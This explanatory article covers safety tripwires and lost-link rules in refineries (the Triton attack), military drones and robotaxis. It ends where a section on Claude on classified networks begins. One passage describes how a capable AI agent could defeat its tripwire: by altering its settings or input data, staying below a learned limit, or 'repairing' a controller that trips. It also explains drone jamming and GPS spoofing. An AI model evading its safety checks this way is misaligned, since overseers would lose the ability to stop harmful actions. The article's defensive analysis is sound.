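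### Why the plant stopped

The shutdown needed no outside message. It worked even though nobody in the control room knew anything was wrong, so a remote supervisor with a stop button would have had no reason to press it.

But the controllers stopped the plant because the attackers had made a programming mistake, not because of a dangerous pressure or temperature. Without the mistake, the refinery would probably have kept running with safety controllers that the attackers could switch off at will. The yearly test might not have revealed the tampering. The λT/2 formula assumes that a test finds every hidden failure, but malware could let a controller pass its test and then fail to respond in a real emergency.

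The safety system also gave a warning in June, when it shut down the plant for no apparent reason. Schneider's engineers looked for a broken part, as they normally would after a needless trip, which gave the attackers two more months. Intruders are harder to spot at a plant that often trips needlessly, because one more unexplained shutdown does not stand out.

The attackers got in through the connection that engineers used for maintenance. A safety controller needs some way to receive corrected limits and new logic, and anyone who controls that connection can disable the safety shutdown. At Petro Rabigh, the connection was reachable from the internet through two other networks.

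### Closing the maintenance path

The FBI recommends keeping the key out of "program" mode except during authorised changes, checking its position regularly, and showing an alarm on the operators' screens whenever someone leaves it in that mode. On the podcast's figures, an engineer working alone would spend 40 minutes walking for each change, because they would have to go out to turn the key before loading the program and again afterwards. That is very little time compared with a ten-day outage, but over dozens of small changes it is annoying enough to tempt people to leave the key in "program" mode. The alarm helps because it alerts everyone in the control room to this shortcut without slowing down the work.

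The controller's key has to be in the right position before an attack. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), which uses another name for Triton, found that a compromised controller accepted the attackers' commands regardless of the key's position, so turning the key back afterwards would not have locked them out.

The FBI also advises plants to put safety controllers and the workstations that program them on their own isolated network. If other departments need the safety system's data, a one-way link like those at nuclear plants can send it out. Specialists would then have to travel to the site for repairs, as they do at nuclear plants, and their travel time would prolong the outage if the fault had already stopped production.

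Software updates are no substitute for this separation. Schneider's investigators found that Triton exploited a previously unknown flaw in the company's products, although *TRISIS Malware* (December 2017), an early analysis by the security company Dragos, concluded that it did not rely on any inherent vulnerability in them. Schneider fixed the flaw in June 2018, but the FBI warned almost four years later that some plants were still using older versions.

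A more drastic option is to build the logic from relays (electrically operated switches) and fixed wiring. Safety systems worked this way before the 1980s. Nobody can reprogram a relay over a network, but changing a limit may mean rewiring a cabinet, and large plants need more logic than engineers can practically wire by hand. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety engineers objected that software was harder to check and too easy to change, and the Triton attack showed that the second objection was right.

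### Tripwires for machines that AI controls

Using AI in safety systems now raises similar objections. IEC 61508, the international standard for these systems, dates from 2010 and does not permit AI in them, according to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026). Engineers must be able to check a safety function against a written specification and predict its response every time, but an AI system's specification is only implicit in its training data. In 2024 the standards bodies ISO and IEC published a document on ways to use AI in developing, diagnosing and running safety functions. As of July 2026 they were turning it into a formal standard.

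A machine run by an AI system can still have a conventional tripwire. If the AI system controls a furnace, for instance, a separate safety controller can cut off the fuel at a fixed temperature. The limit depends on what the furnace can withstand, so engineers can set it without understanding how the AI system works.

Engineers do need to know how often the AI system will reach the limit. Suppose a furnace under ordinary control overheats once every ten years, and its tripwire has the single sensor described earlier, which misses one emergency in 230. The tripwire would then fail to prevent an accident about once every 2,300 years. If an AI system overheated the furnace every week, an emergency would occur within days of the sensor breaking, long before the yearly test could reveal the fault. Accidents would then happen about as often as sensor failures, which occur every 114 years. Engineers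 who replace a cautious controller with an AI system therefore have to recalculate the risk, even if they leave the tripwire unchanged.

Some machines have no safety system separate from their controls. In railway signalling, a wrong "go" signal is itself dangerous, so the whole control system has to meet the safety standard. A fixed limit on one measurement would not make an AI signaller safe.

### Tripwires for AI that works on networks

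An AI agent that writes software or manages a company's computers has no measurable danger point comparable to the pressure at which a vessel bursts. Its operator can limit things that are easy to count, such as money spent, files deleted or data sent out. But an agent can do serious harm with one small command that looks permitted, and a harmless backup may send out more data than a theft.

The operator could instead use another AI model to judge each action, but harmful actions are rare, so most of its alarms would be false. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, one of which is harmful. A detector that catches 99% of harmful actions and flags one harmless action in 1,000 would needlessly stop the agents about 1,000 times a day.

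Two-out-of-three voting would cut this to about three needless stops a day if the detectors made their mistakes independently, but models trained on similar data are unlikely to do so. If only 5% of their false alarms had a shared cause, there would still be about 50 needless stops a day. That is too many automatic shutdowns for most companies, though staff might manage to review 50 alarms a day. A sensible approach is to follow the process industry in setting two limits, so that uncertain signs of trouble raise an alarm and only a few clear violations, such as an attempt to open a forbidden file, stop the system.

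Stopping an agent also takes some care. If it halts halfway through moving a database, the database may be left unusable, much as a chemical plant can be dangerous if it stops in the middle of a reaction. The operator may have to let certain tasks finish or build in a way to reverse them.

The larger difference is that a capable AI agent might be able to defeat its tripwire, while rising pressure cannot tamper with the sensor that measures it. The agent might change the tripwire's settings, alter the data the tripwire receives, or learn where the limit lies and stay just below it. Even a non-hostile agent told to keep a plant running might treat a controller that keeps tripping as faulty and "repair" it. An AI system under test could interfere with alarms in its test environment in the same ways if it can reach them.

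The remedies for Triton help against the first two of these. The tripwire should have its own sensors and network, the agent should have no account on any machine that can program it, and changing the tripwire should require a person to turn a key. These rules are inconvenient for a company that uses AI agents for maintenance, because the agents can't repair the safety equipment, where a fault can stop the whole plant. The rules also don't prevent an agent from staying just below a limit it has learned, so the operator needs telemetry to see what the agent does when no alarm sounds.

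## Military drones that lose their control link

A drone in flight cannot simply shut down as a refinery can, and its pilot may be thousands of kilometres away. When the control link fails, the drone's flight computer must therefore carry out a plan that engineers or pilots loaded beforehand. In a war, the enemy may cut the link to trigger that plan.

### The link and three ways to attack it

A remotely piloted aircraft receives steering commands over an uplink and sends video and flight data back over a downlink. At short range both travel by direct radio, which needs a nearly straight path. With the pilot's antenna at ground level, an aircraft h metres up drops below the radio horizon at about 4.1√h kilometres, which is about 225 km at 3,000 metres and 13 km at 10 metres. Flights beyond this range need a relay, often a satellite 36,000 km above the equator. A command then takes about a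 quarter of a second to arrive, and the pilot waits another quarter of a second to see the result.

The simplest attack is jamming, which drowns the signal in noise. Radio power falls with the square of distance. If the jammer and the pilot's transmitter are equally powerful and both have a clear path to the drone, then:

**Noise ÷ signal = (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²**

A drone 10 km from its pilot and 1 km from a jammer receives 100 times as much noise as signal. Directional antennas and rapid frequency changes help, but a drone attacking a defended target keeps moving towards the jammer and away from its pilot. The jammer may block only the commands, leaving the pilot able to see the video but not steer, because the drone sends video to a receiver beside the pilot, much further from the jammer.

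Eavesdropping is harder to notice, since the eavesdropper transmits nothing. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had recorded live video from American drones using SkyGrabber, a $26 program for capturing satellite downloads. US forces found the recordings on militants' laptops. The drones sent the video unencrypted, a weakness that US officials had known about since the Bosnian war in the 1990s. The newspaper found no sign that the militants had taken control of a drone, but they could learn from the video which places the Americans were watching.

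Forging commands is much harder if the aircraft accepts only properly signed messages. An attacker may find it easier to forge the satellite navigation signals the aircraft uses to find its position, since these reach it by a separate path.

### Lost-link rules

A lost-link rule is a dead-man timer that starts a flight plan when the pilot's messages stop arriving. For example, a drone might hold its course for 30 seconds, climb, circle for ten minutes and then fly home. If the link returns at any stage, the pilot can take over again.

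| Step | When it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course | The link drops out for a few seconds. | At 100 km/h, the drone flies more than 800 metres in 30 seconds with nobody steering. |
| Climb | A hill or the horizon blocks the signal. | The drone comes into view of more jammers and may cross the path of other aircraft. |
| Circle | The pilots need time to fix their equipment. | The drone uses up fuel, and the jammer may still be there. |
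| Fly home | The jamming covers only a small area. | The drone needs to know its true position, and it may lead the enemy to its base. |
| Land at once | Flying on would endanger people. | The ground may be unsuitable, and whoever is there can take the drone. |
| End the flight | The drone is heading for a city or a border. | The wreck may hit someone, and the military loses the aircraft. |

The best response to a lost control link depends on why the link failed, which the drone's computer usually can't determine. A hill, a broken antenna and a jammer can all cause the same loss of signal. Climbing is a good response when a hill is blocking the signal, but a poor one when a jammer is.

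Ending a flight is safest when the operators still have a link and can choose the place, because an automatic timer would end it regardless of what was underneath. In March 2012 an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, could not lock on to the landing system of its ship, USS Simpson. According to NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps*, the operators made several approaches, moved the aircraft a safe distance away and ended the flight in the sea. The crew recovered it that night.

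### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

The lost-link rule itself had failed on another Fire Scout two years earlier. On 2 August 2010 Navy operators lost contact with the helicopter about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland, as FlightGlobal reported. Instead of returning to base as it should have, it flew 23 miles north-northwest into the restricted airspace around the capital. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* put it about 40 miles from Washington. The helicopter weighed up to 3,150 pounds, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

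The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) added that a user's action had contributed. Accounts also differ on what the helicopter should have done. A Navy spokesman said it should have flown straight back to the airfield and landed, while Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) said it should have circled.

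The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station. Without that station, they would have had to wait for the software to recover or the fuel to run out, or ask someone to shoot the helicopter down. Engadget noted that the US Air Force had to bring down one of its own MQ-9 Reapers over Afghanistan in September 2009.

The Fire Scout's backup rule did not run when the link failed. Engineers can reduce this risk by putting the timer and a simple return plan on a separate computer, much as a refinery separates its safety controllers from its ordinary controls. They also need to test the rule by deliberately cutting the link in flight.

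### The RQ-170 lost over Iran

In December 2011 Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone. The two countries disagree about how Iran got it.

In one account, published in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an Iranian engineer said that Iranian specialists jammed a U.S. drone's control link, which forced it onto autopilot. They then sent false GPS signals that made it land where they wanted. According to passages reproduced by the security expert Schneier (2011) in *More on the Captured U.S. Drone*, they did not have to break the protection on the drone's commands.

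American officials rejected this claim. One told Fox News it was "ludicrous". General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Reuters that the service knew the cause of the loss but would not release it, and was certain that Iran was not involved, according to SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone*.

The method the engineer described could work in principle. A GPS receiver calculates its distance from several satellites using the travel time of their signals. A signal that seems to arrive one microsecond late adds 300 metres to the distance. A forger can shift the calculated position by transmitting stronger signals with chosen delays.

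Suppose the drone's lost-link rule sends it to its home base, H, and the forger wants it to land at L. The autopilot steers until the calculated position equals H. If the forger shifts every calculated position by d, the drone arrives at H − d, so the forger needs d = H − L. If the landing site is 200 km west of the base, the false positions must be 200 km east of the true ones. The forger therefore has to know or guess where the lost-link rule will send the drone.

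A shift that large should be detectable, because aircraft also carry gyroscopes and accelerometers, which can be used to estimate position without any outside signal. A good set drifts by roughly 2 km an hour, so after a two-hour flight its estimate would be off by a few kilometres, not 200. If the Iranian account is true, the RQ-170 either lacked an effective cross-check or the forgers found a way around it. Western experts consulted by the Christian Science Monitor found the scenario plausible, but neither government has published evidence that would confirm or refute it.

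Designers should take the method seriously even if Iran never used it, because it exploits the drone's own safety rule of flying home when it loses its control link. During that flight, no pilot can notice that the ground in the video doesn't match the map.

### Two ways around jamming in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine rely heavily on first-person-view drones, small attack aircraft that pilots steer by watching live video. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilots' skill. Jamming was a major reason. Designers responded by protecting the link to the pilot or building drones that could finish an attack without it.

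Russian forces began using fibre-optic drones in significant numbers in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable as light, so a radio jammer has no effect and an eavesdropper cannot pick up the video from a distance. The pilot also keeps a clear picture down to ground level, where a radio drone often drops below the horizon and loses its signal.

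The main drawback of fibre-optic cable is its weight. Standard coated fibre weighs about 70 grams per kilometre, so 20 km weighs 1.4 kg and 40 km weighs 2.8 kg, not including the spool. A drone that can lift 3 kg has almost no capacity left for a warhead at the longer distance. Ranges of 10 to 20 km were common in 2025, and manufacturers advertised 40 km or more for larger models. Enemy soldiers can sometimes follow the cable back to the pilot. The cable can also snag on trees or break, so a fibre-optic drone still needs a rule for what to do when its link fails.

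The alternative is to track the target on board. The pilot flies the drone to the area by radio and marks a target on the screen. Software then follows the target in the camera image and steers the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the link. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, an American think tank, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need fewer than two drones per hit instead of almost seven. These are rough wartime estimates, but even a much smaller improvement would justify adding a cheap camera and chip.

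The drone-software company Auterion announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 such guidance kits by the end of that year. Ukraine was making millions of drones, so the order covered only a small share of them.

Neither a control cable nor onboard tracking replaces the other. A cable preserves the pilot's control until impact, but it limits range and ties each drone to one ground station. Onboard tracking adds little weight and has no fixed range limit, but the pilot can't call off the attack once the link is lost.

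### What the Pentagon requires

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012. The original text had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles, meaning weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. If communications degraded or failed, such a weapon could not select and attack new targets by itself, but it could still finish an attack on a target an operator had already chosen.

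The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits that clause but keeps a more general rule. Weapons must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If they can't, they must end the attack or get further instructions from the operator. A jammed weapon cannot get instructions, so it must stop once it passes those limits. The directive does not require it to stop earlier merely because the link is down.

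For most weapons that would choose their own targets after losing contact with an operator, the 2023 version replaces the earlier prohibition with a requirement for approval. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A drone that switched to choosing its own targets whenever it lost contact would fit this definition, even if a pilot normally chose them. Three senior officials would usually have to approve it before development, and three before deployment, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

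Under the directive, a weapon that tracks one tank the pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, but one that searches for any tank of a particular model is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a "specific target group". The directive exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones. This exemption probably covers a fibre-optic attack drone if its pilot steers it all the way. The directive also excludes unarmed aircraft, so it sets no lost-link rules for a surveillance drone like the RQ-170.

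Some autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming attacks don't need the senior reviews if an operator supervises them. The operator must be able to end the weapon's attack in time to prevent unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Read literally, it would deny this exemption to a weapon whose only stop command travels over a jammable radio.

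In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the latest update to the Pentagon's directive. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but it has no specific rule for a lost link.

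Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline was 3 September. A Washington Examiner commentary that week, *Trump's AI mandate*, treated the update as still to come.

### Whether jamming justifies autonomy

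An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Fibre-optic cable is little help there, since targets may be hundreds of kilometres away across open sea. The article also objects to the phrase "in the loop" for human control, because it implies continuous oversight that existing weapons do not have. For instance, nobody can recall an artillery shell, so the important judgement comes before firing.

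The comparison with an artillery shell is convincing for a drone that tracks a target its pilot has marked. At 100 km/h, the drone covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds, and a shell can easily be in the air that long. The pilot saw the target moments before losing control, and little has time to change before the drone reaches it.

The comparison is much weaker for a drone that searches for targets. In half an hour at the same speed, it could scan a strip 50 km long. If it passes 500 civilian vehicles and its software mistakes one in 1,000 for a military target, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The commander who launched the drone would have assessed the area as a whole without seeing the vehicle it hit.

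Critics also worry that the drone would lose human control when the situation is least clear. Heavy jamming often accompanies an attack, when people and vehicles are moving and the pilot's last picture soon goes out of date. A pilot with a working link might notice soldiers surrendering or an ambulance arriving beside the target, but software that recognises tanks may not. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called frontier AI systems "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

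The enemy can also choose when to jam. If a drone starts selecting its own targets when it loses its link, the enemy can trigger that mode by jamming and then show the drone decoys. This resembles the Iranian engineer's account of the RQ-170, in which jamming cut the pilot's link and false signals misled the autopilot. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the Pentagon's list of possible causes of failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys.

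Anyone with a jammer can easily stop a drone that goes home whenever it loses contact. The 2012 rule was a sensible compromise, since it let a weapon finish an attack its operator had chosen but not start another. However, an enemy who jams the link before the pilot has marked a target still defeats the drone. That weakness may be too serious for a weapon that has seconds to shoot down missiles approaching a ship, but it seems worth accepting for a drone that searches a town.

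Congress has considered requiring that humans be able to regain control of autonomous military systems. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control when an enemy jams or spoofs an autonomous system. Independent testers would also have to attack each weapon that can operate without human supervision, under realistic conditions that include disrupted communications. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar fail-safe requirement in its draft of the annual defence bill (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), though its passage was uncertain.

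Kelly's bill applies the fail-safe requirement only "when appropriate given system design", and that exception could be large. To keep manual control of a distant drone when its link is jammed, a designer would have to add a second link that the same jammer can't block, such as a narrow-beam satellite connection. A small attack drone may have no room for one, in which case people can control it only by choosing its target and limits before the link fails.

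## Robotaxis and the remote staff who assist them

A robotaxi carries passengers without a driver and, unlike a drone in flight, can stop. Robotaxi companies therefore let their cars drive themselves and keep a small remote staff for situations that the software can't resolve. But a stopped car can block an ambulance, and many cars stopping at once caused a lot of trouble in San Francisco and Wuhan.

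### Watching, advising and driving

Remote staff can have three levels of authority over a car. Staff who monitor it receive its location, camera images and fault reports. Staff who advise it can also answer queries from its software or suggest a path around an obstacle, but the software determines whether the car follows the advice. Staff who drive it control the steering, brakes and accelerator directly.

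| Authority | What a forged message could do | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Nothing, if data only flows out of the car | The car drives on unseen |
| Advising | Give a wrong answer or suggest a bad path, which the car may reject | The car resolves the question itself or waits |
| Driving | Move the car, within any limits its software enforces | The car has to take over or brake, perhaps in the middle of a manoeuvre |

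In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff could do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only advise, and that its trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also ruled out remote driving.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, told Markey that its staff do not watch cars continuously and advise a car only when its software sends a request. One of its tools comes close to driving. If a car has stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, specially trained staff can make it move out of the lane at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo had used this tool only in training.

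Tesla's staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. They have to start from a standstill, and the system first checks the quality of the connection. Baidu, the Chinese company behind the Apollo Go robotaxis, announced a remote driving service in 2020 that lets staff use a 5G mobile network to take control of a car in exceptional emergencies.

Remote driving needs a much faster link than remote advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car covers about 4 metres in that time at 50 km/h, but only 1.3 metres at Tesla's 10 mph limit. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that messages between its cars and staff typically take 150 milliseconds each way for American centres and 250 for those abroad. These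 delays are short enough for advice because the car keeps steering and braking by itself.

### What forged advice can and cannot do

An attacker who took over a remote driver's workstation could steer the car, but one who took over a remote adviser's workstation could only send it suggestions. The companies design their cars to reject any suggestions that look unsafe. If the attacker suggested a path through a pedestrian, the car should reject it because its own sensors can detect the pedestrian.

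This protection is weakest when the car can't judge the situation, which is often why it asks for advice. Markey's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant, and a forged answer could have had the same effect.

Besides sending its cars advice, Waymo can order the whole fleet to pull over and can update the driving software. An attacker who forged the order could block streets across a city, and one who forged a software update could change how every car drives. Limiting what the remote staff can do doesn't protect against either attack.

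Some cars have had software flaws that let outsiders control them remotely. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep Cherokee over a mobile phone network while a Wired journalist sat at the wheel. They entered through the entertainment system and reached the network that carries commands to the engine and brakes. Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep, had no staff who drove its cars remotely. It recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to correct the software. Aurora's assurance that outsiders can't drive its trucks depends on the trucks having no such flaw.

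### The minimal risk condition

The safe state of a self-driving vehicle is called its minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineering body whose definitions many regulators use, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car might stop in a parking space, on the hard shoulder or, if it cannot reach a safer place, in its lane.

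A car that has lost only its remote link can still detect its surroundings and steer, so it can drive to a place out of the traffic, while one that has lost its cameras may have to stop at once. The car's checks of its own sensors and brakes can distinguish these cases.

Waymo told Markey that its cars can keep driving without the link to remote staff until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars either move to a safe position or stay in one. Markey's report points out that these plans depend on the car being able to reach such a place without advice. The car may be unable to do so if it was waiting for advice when the link failed.

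### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, according to Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, however, a car's software requests confirmation from remote staff and waits for their response. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

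The cars had few problems until about 5 p.m., around sunset, when their requests for remote help rose far above the usual level and staff fell behind. At these junctions, a car that received no answer stayed where it was, so the help worked as permission, although Waymo calls it advice.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 staff can each answer two requests a minute. Together they can answer 40, so if 50 arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. It has not published how many were on duty that evening.

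Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, or almost two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported this as the number of stalled cars rather than stops. Heavy traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, but Waymo's roadside teams and tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars.

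City agencies described the consequences in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third Waymo to make room for more crews. Waymos also blocked public transport vehicles in at least seven places, delaying one by 41 minutes.

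Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. The city's dispatchers made 31 calls to it, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting effective help.

At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. The city received the most reports of problems between 6 and 8 p.m., because suspending the service did not immediately clear the streets.

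Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because the cars waited for confirmation as Waymo had intended, but the company had let far more cars depend on its staff at once than the staff could handle.

Waymo has since begun alerting its managers when requests about dark traffic lights surge. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should prevent a similar backlog, but cars will cross more dark junctions without a human check. The risk depends on how often staff used to correct the cars' decisions, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often staff intervene.

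The changes did not prevent another stoppage on 4 July 2026, when the traffic lights had power but the cars faced crowds and heavy traffic. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, and others stopped in traffic lanes, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

### The stoppage in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars began stopping in the road in Wuhan, in central China. A traffic police officer said that at least 100 were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that the first cars stopped at 8:57 p.m. and that some passengers were stranded on an expressway. There were minor collisions, but police reported no injuries.

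Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. One pressed the emergency button, reached customer service in seconds and left the car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another pressed it repeatedly but was cut off each time, then phoned the company more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

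Police blamed a "system failure", and by early September Baidu had not published the cause. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal risk rule that made them stop where they were. If so, the rule was badly chosen, because cars that had lost only their connection could probably have driven to the hard shoulder or the next exit instead of stopping in a fast lane.

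The same commentary describes a mandatory national standard that China's drafters finished in June. The standard would require a car's onboard system to handle the situation itself when the link is unstable or remote assistance fails.

San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that China suspended new robotaxi permits a few weeks after the stoppage and had resumed issuing them by July. In August, Apollo Go returned to some outlying parts of Wuhan.

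### False stops in a large fleet

A rule that stops a car when its remote connection fails is a dead-man timer, and in a large fleet even a low rate of false alarms can cause many unnecessary stops.

As an illustration, suppose a company sends each car a signal every 10 seconds, and a car stops after missing three in a row. Each signal has a 1% chance of getting lost, independently of the others:

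- **Chance that three given signals in a row are lost:** 0.01³, or one in a million.
- **Time between needless stops for one car:** about a million signals, or 10 million seconds, which is 116 days.
- **Needless stops in a fleet of 3,000:** 3,000 ÷ 116, or about 26 a day.

So a fleet the size of Waymo's would have about one needless stop an hour if its cars ran day and night, which staff could handle. Waiting for a fourth missed signal would reduce this to about one stop every four days, but it would also let a dangerous car drive for another 10 seconds.

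Real outages are worse, because a failed server or mobile network can cut off many cars at once. The same 1% loss could be a single 14-minute outage across the whole fleet each day.

| How the 1% of signals are lost | Stop after three misses | Stop after four misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 26 stops a day, spread out | One stop every four days |
| In one daily outage across the fleet | 3,000 stops at once | 3,000 stops at once |

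If each stopped car then needed two minutes of a remote assistant's time, 70 assistants would take almost an hour and a half to restart them all. Some of the cars would also block roads that the company's recovery teams needed.

The operator could change what the timer triggers instead of setting it to more than 14 minutes. After 30 seconds without contact, a car that is working properly could finish its trip, accept no new passengers and park off the road. This would have been much better in Wuhan, if the commentary is right about the cause. The car would still need separate onboard checks that can stop it at once, because finishing the trip would be a poor response if its own software were the danger.

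### What the rules require

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for them after the San Francisco power cut, including a requirement for backup remote operations (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Waymo already has four centres that can take over each other's work, but extra centres don't help much if total requests exceed what all the staff can answer.

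California approved new rules in April 2026 that require a dedicated permit for remote drivers but only a driving licence for remote assistants, who advise vehicles without driving them (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Companies must also provide a two-way link and answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). When officials order vehicles out of an area, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

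The 30-second limit addresses the hotline delays in San Francisco, but the city's fire department told supervisors that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled vehicle even when firefighters reach them by phone. The two-minute rule requires a command channel that works during a disaster, and companies will have to verify that an order to leave comes from the authorities.

Since 2018, California has required manufacturers to certify that their cars meet current industry standards for resisting cyberattacks and false control commands. The state allows driverless service only for vehicles at the two highest levels of SAE's automation scale. By definition, these vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition without human help, so they should still do so if they lose their link to remote staff.

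Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as driving autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately in the driving. Remote driving therefore doesn't qualify. When nobody in the car is responsible for driving, a licensed operator must be able to detect problems and respond to them. The Act leaves most technical detail about the link between the car and the operator, including its security, to later rules. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

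The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets vehicle regulations that the EU, Britain, Japan and many other countries use, but the United States and China do not. Its Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess and reduce cyber risks, including forged messages and attacks through their own servers, and to keep monitoring for attacks after selling the cars. This regulation has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates.

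UNECE's Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must stop itself. The regulation assumes that someone is in the driver's seat, so it provides little guidance on remote links. UNECE members planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving that includes driverless vehicles, which would take effect in 2027 at the earliest.

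## Claude on classified US military networks

The US military runs outside companies' AI models on networks those companies cannot reach, so isolation affects the vendor and the operator very differently. A robotaxi company, by contrast, usually builds the driving software and also runs the cars.

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. Such systems are rarely described in public, but a legal dispute in 2026 revealed how this one works. Most of the details appear in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

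The technical description comes from sworn statements by two Anthropic executives, who had an interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon submitted no evidence against it, and its lawyers relied on one of the statements to describe the military's own testing.

### What Anthropic cannot see or change

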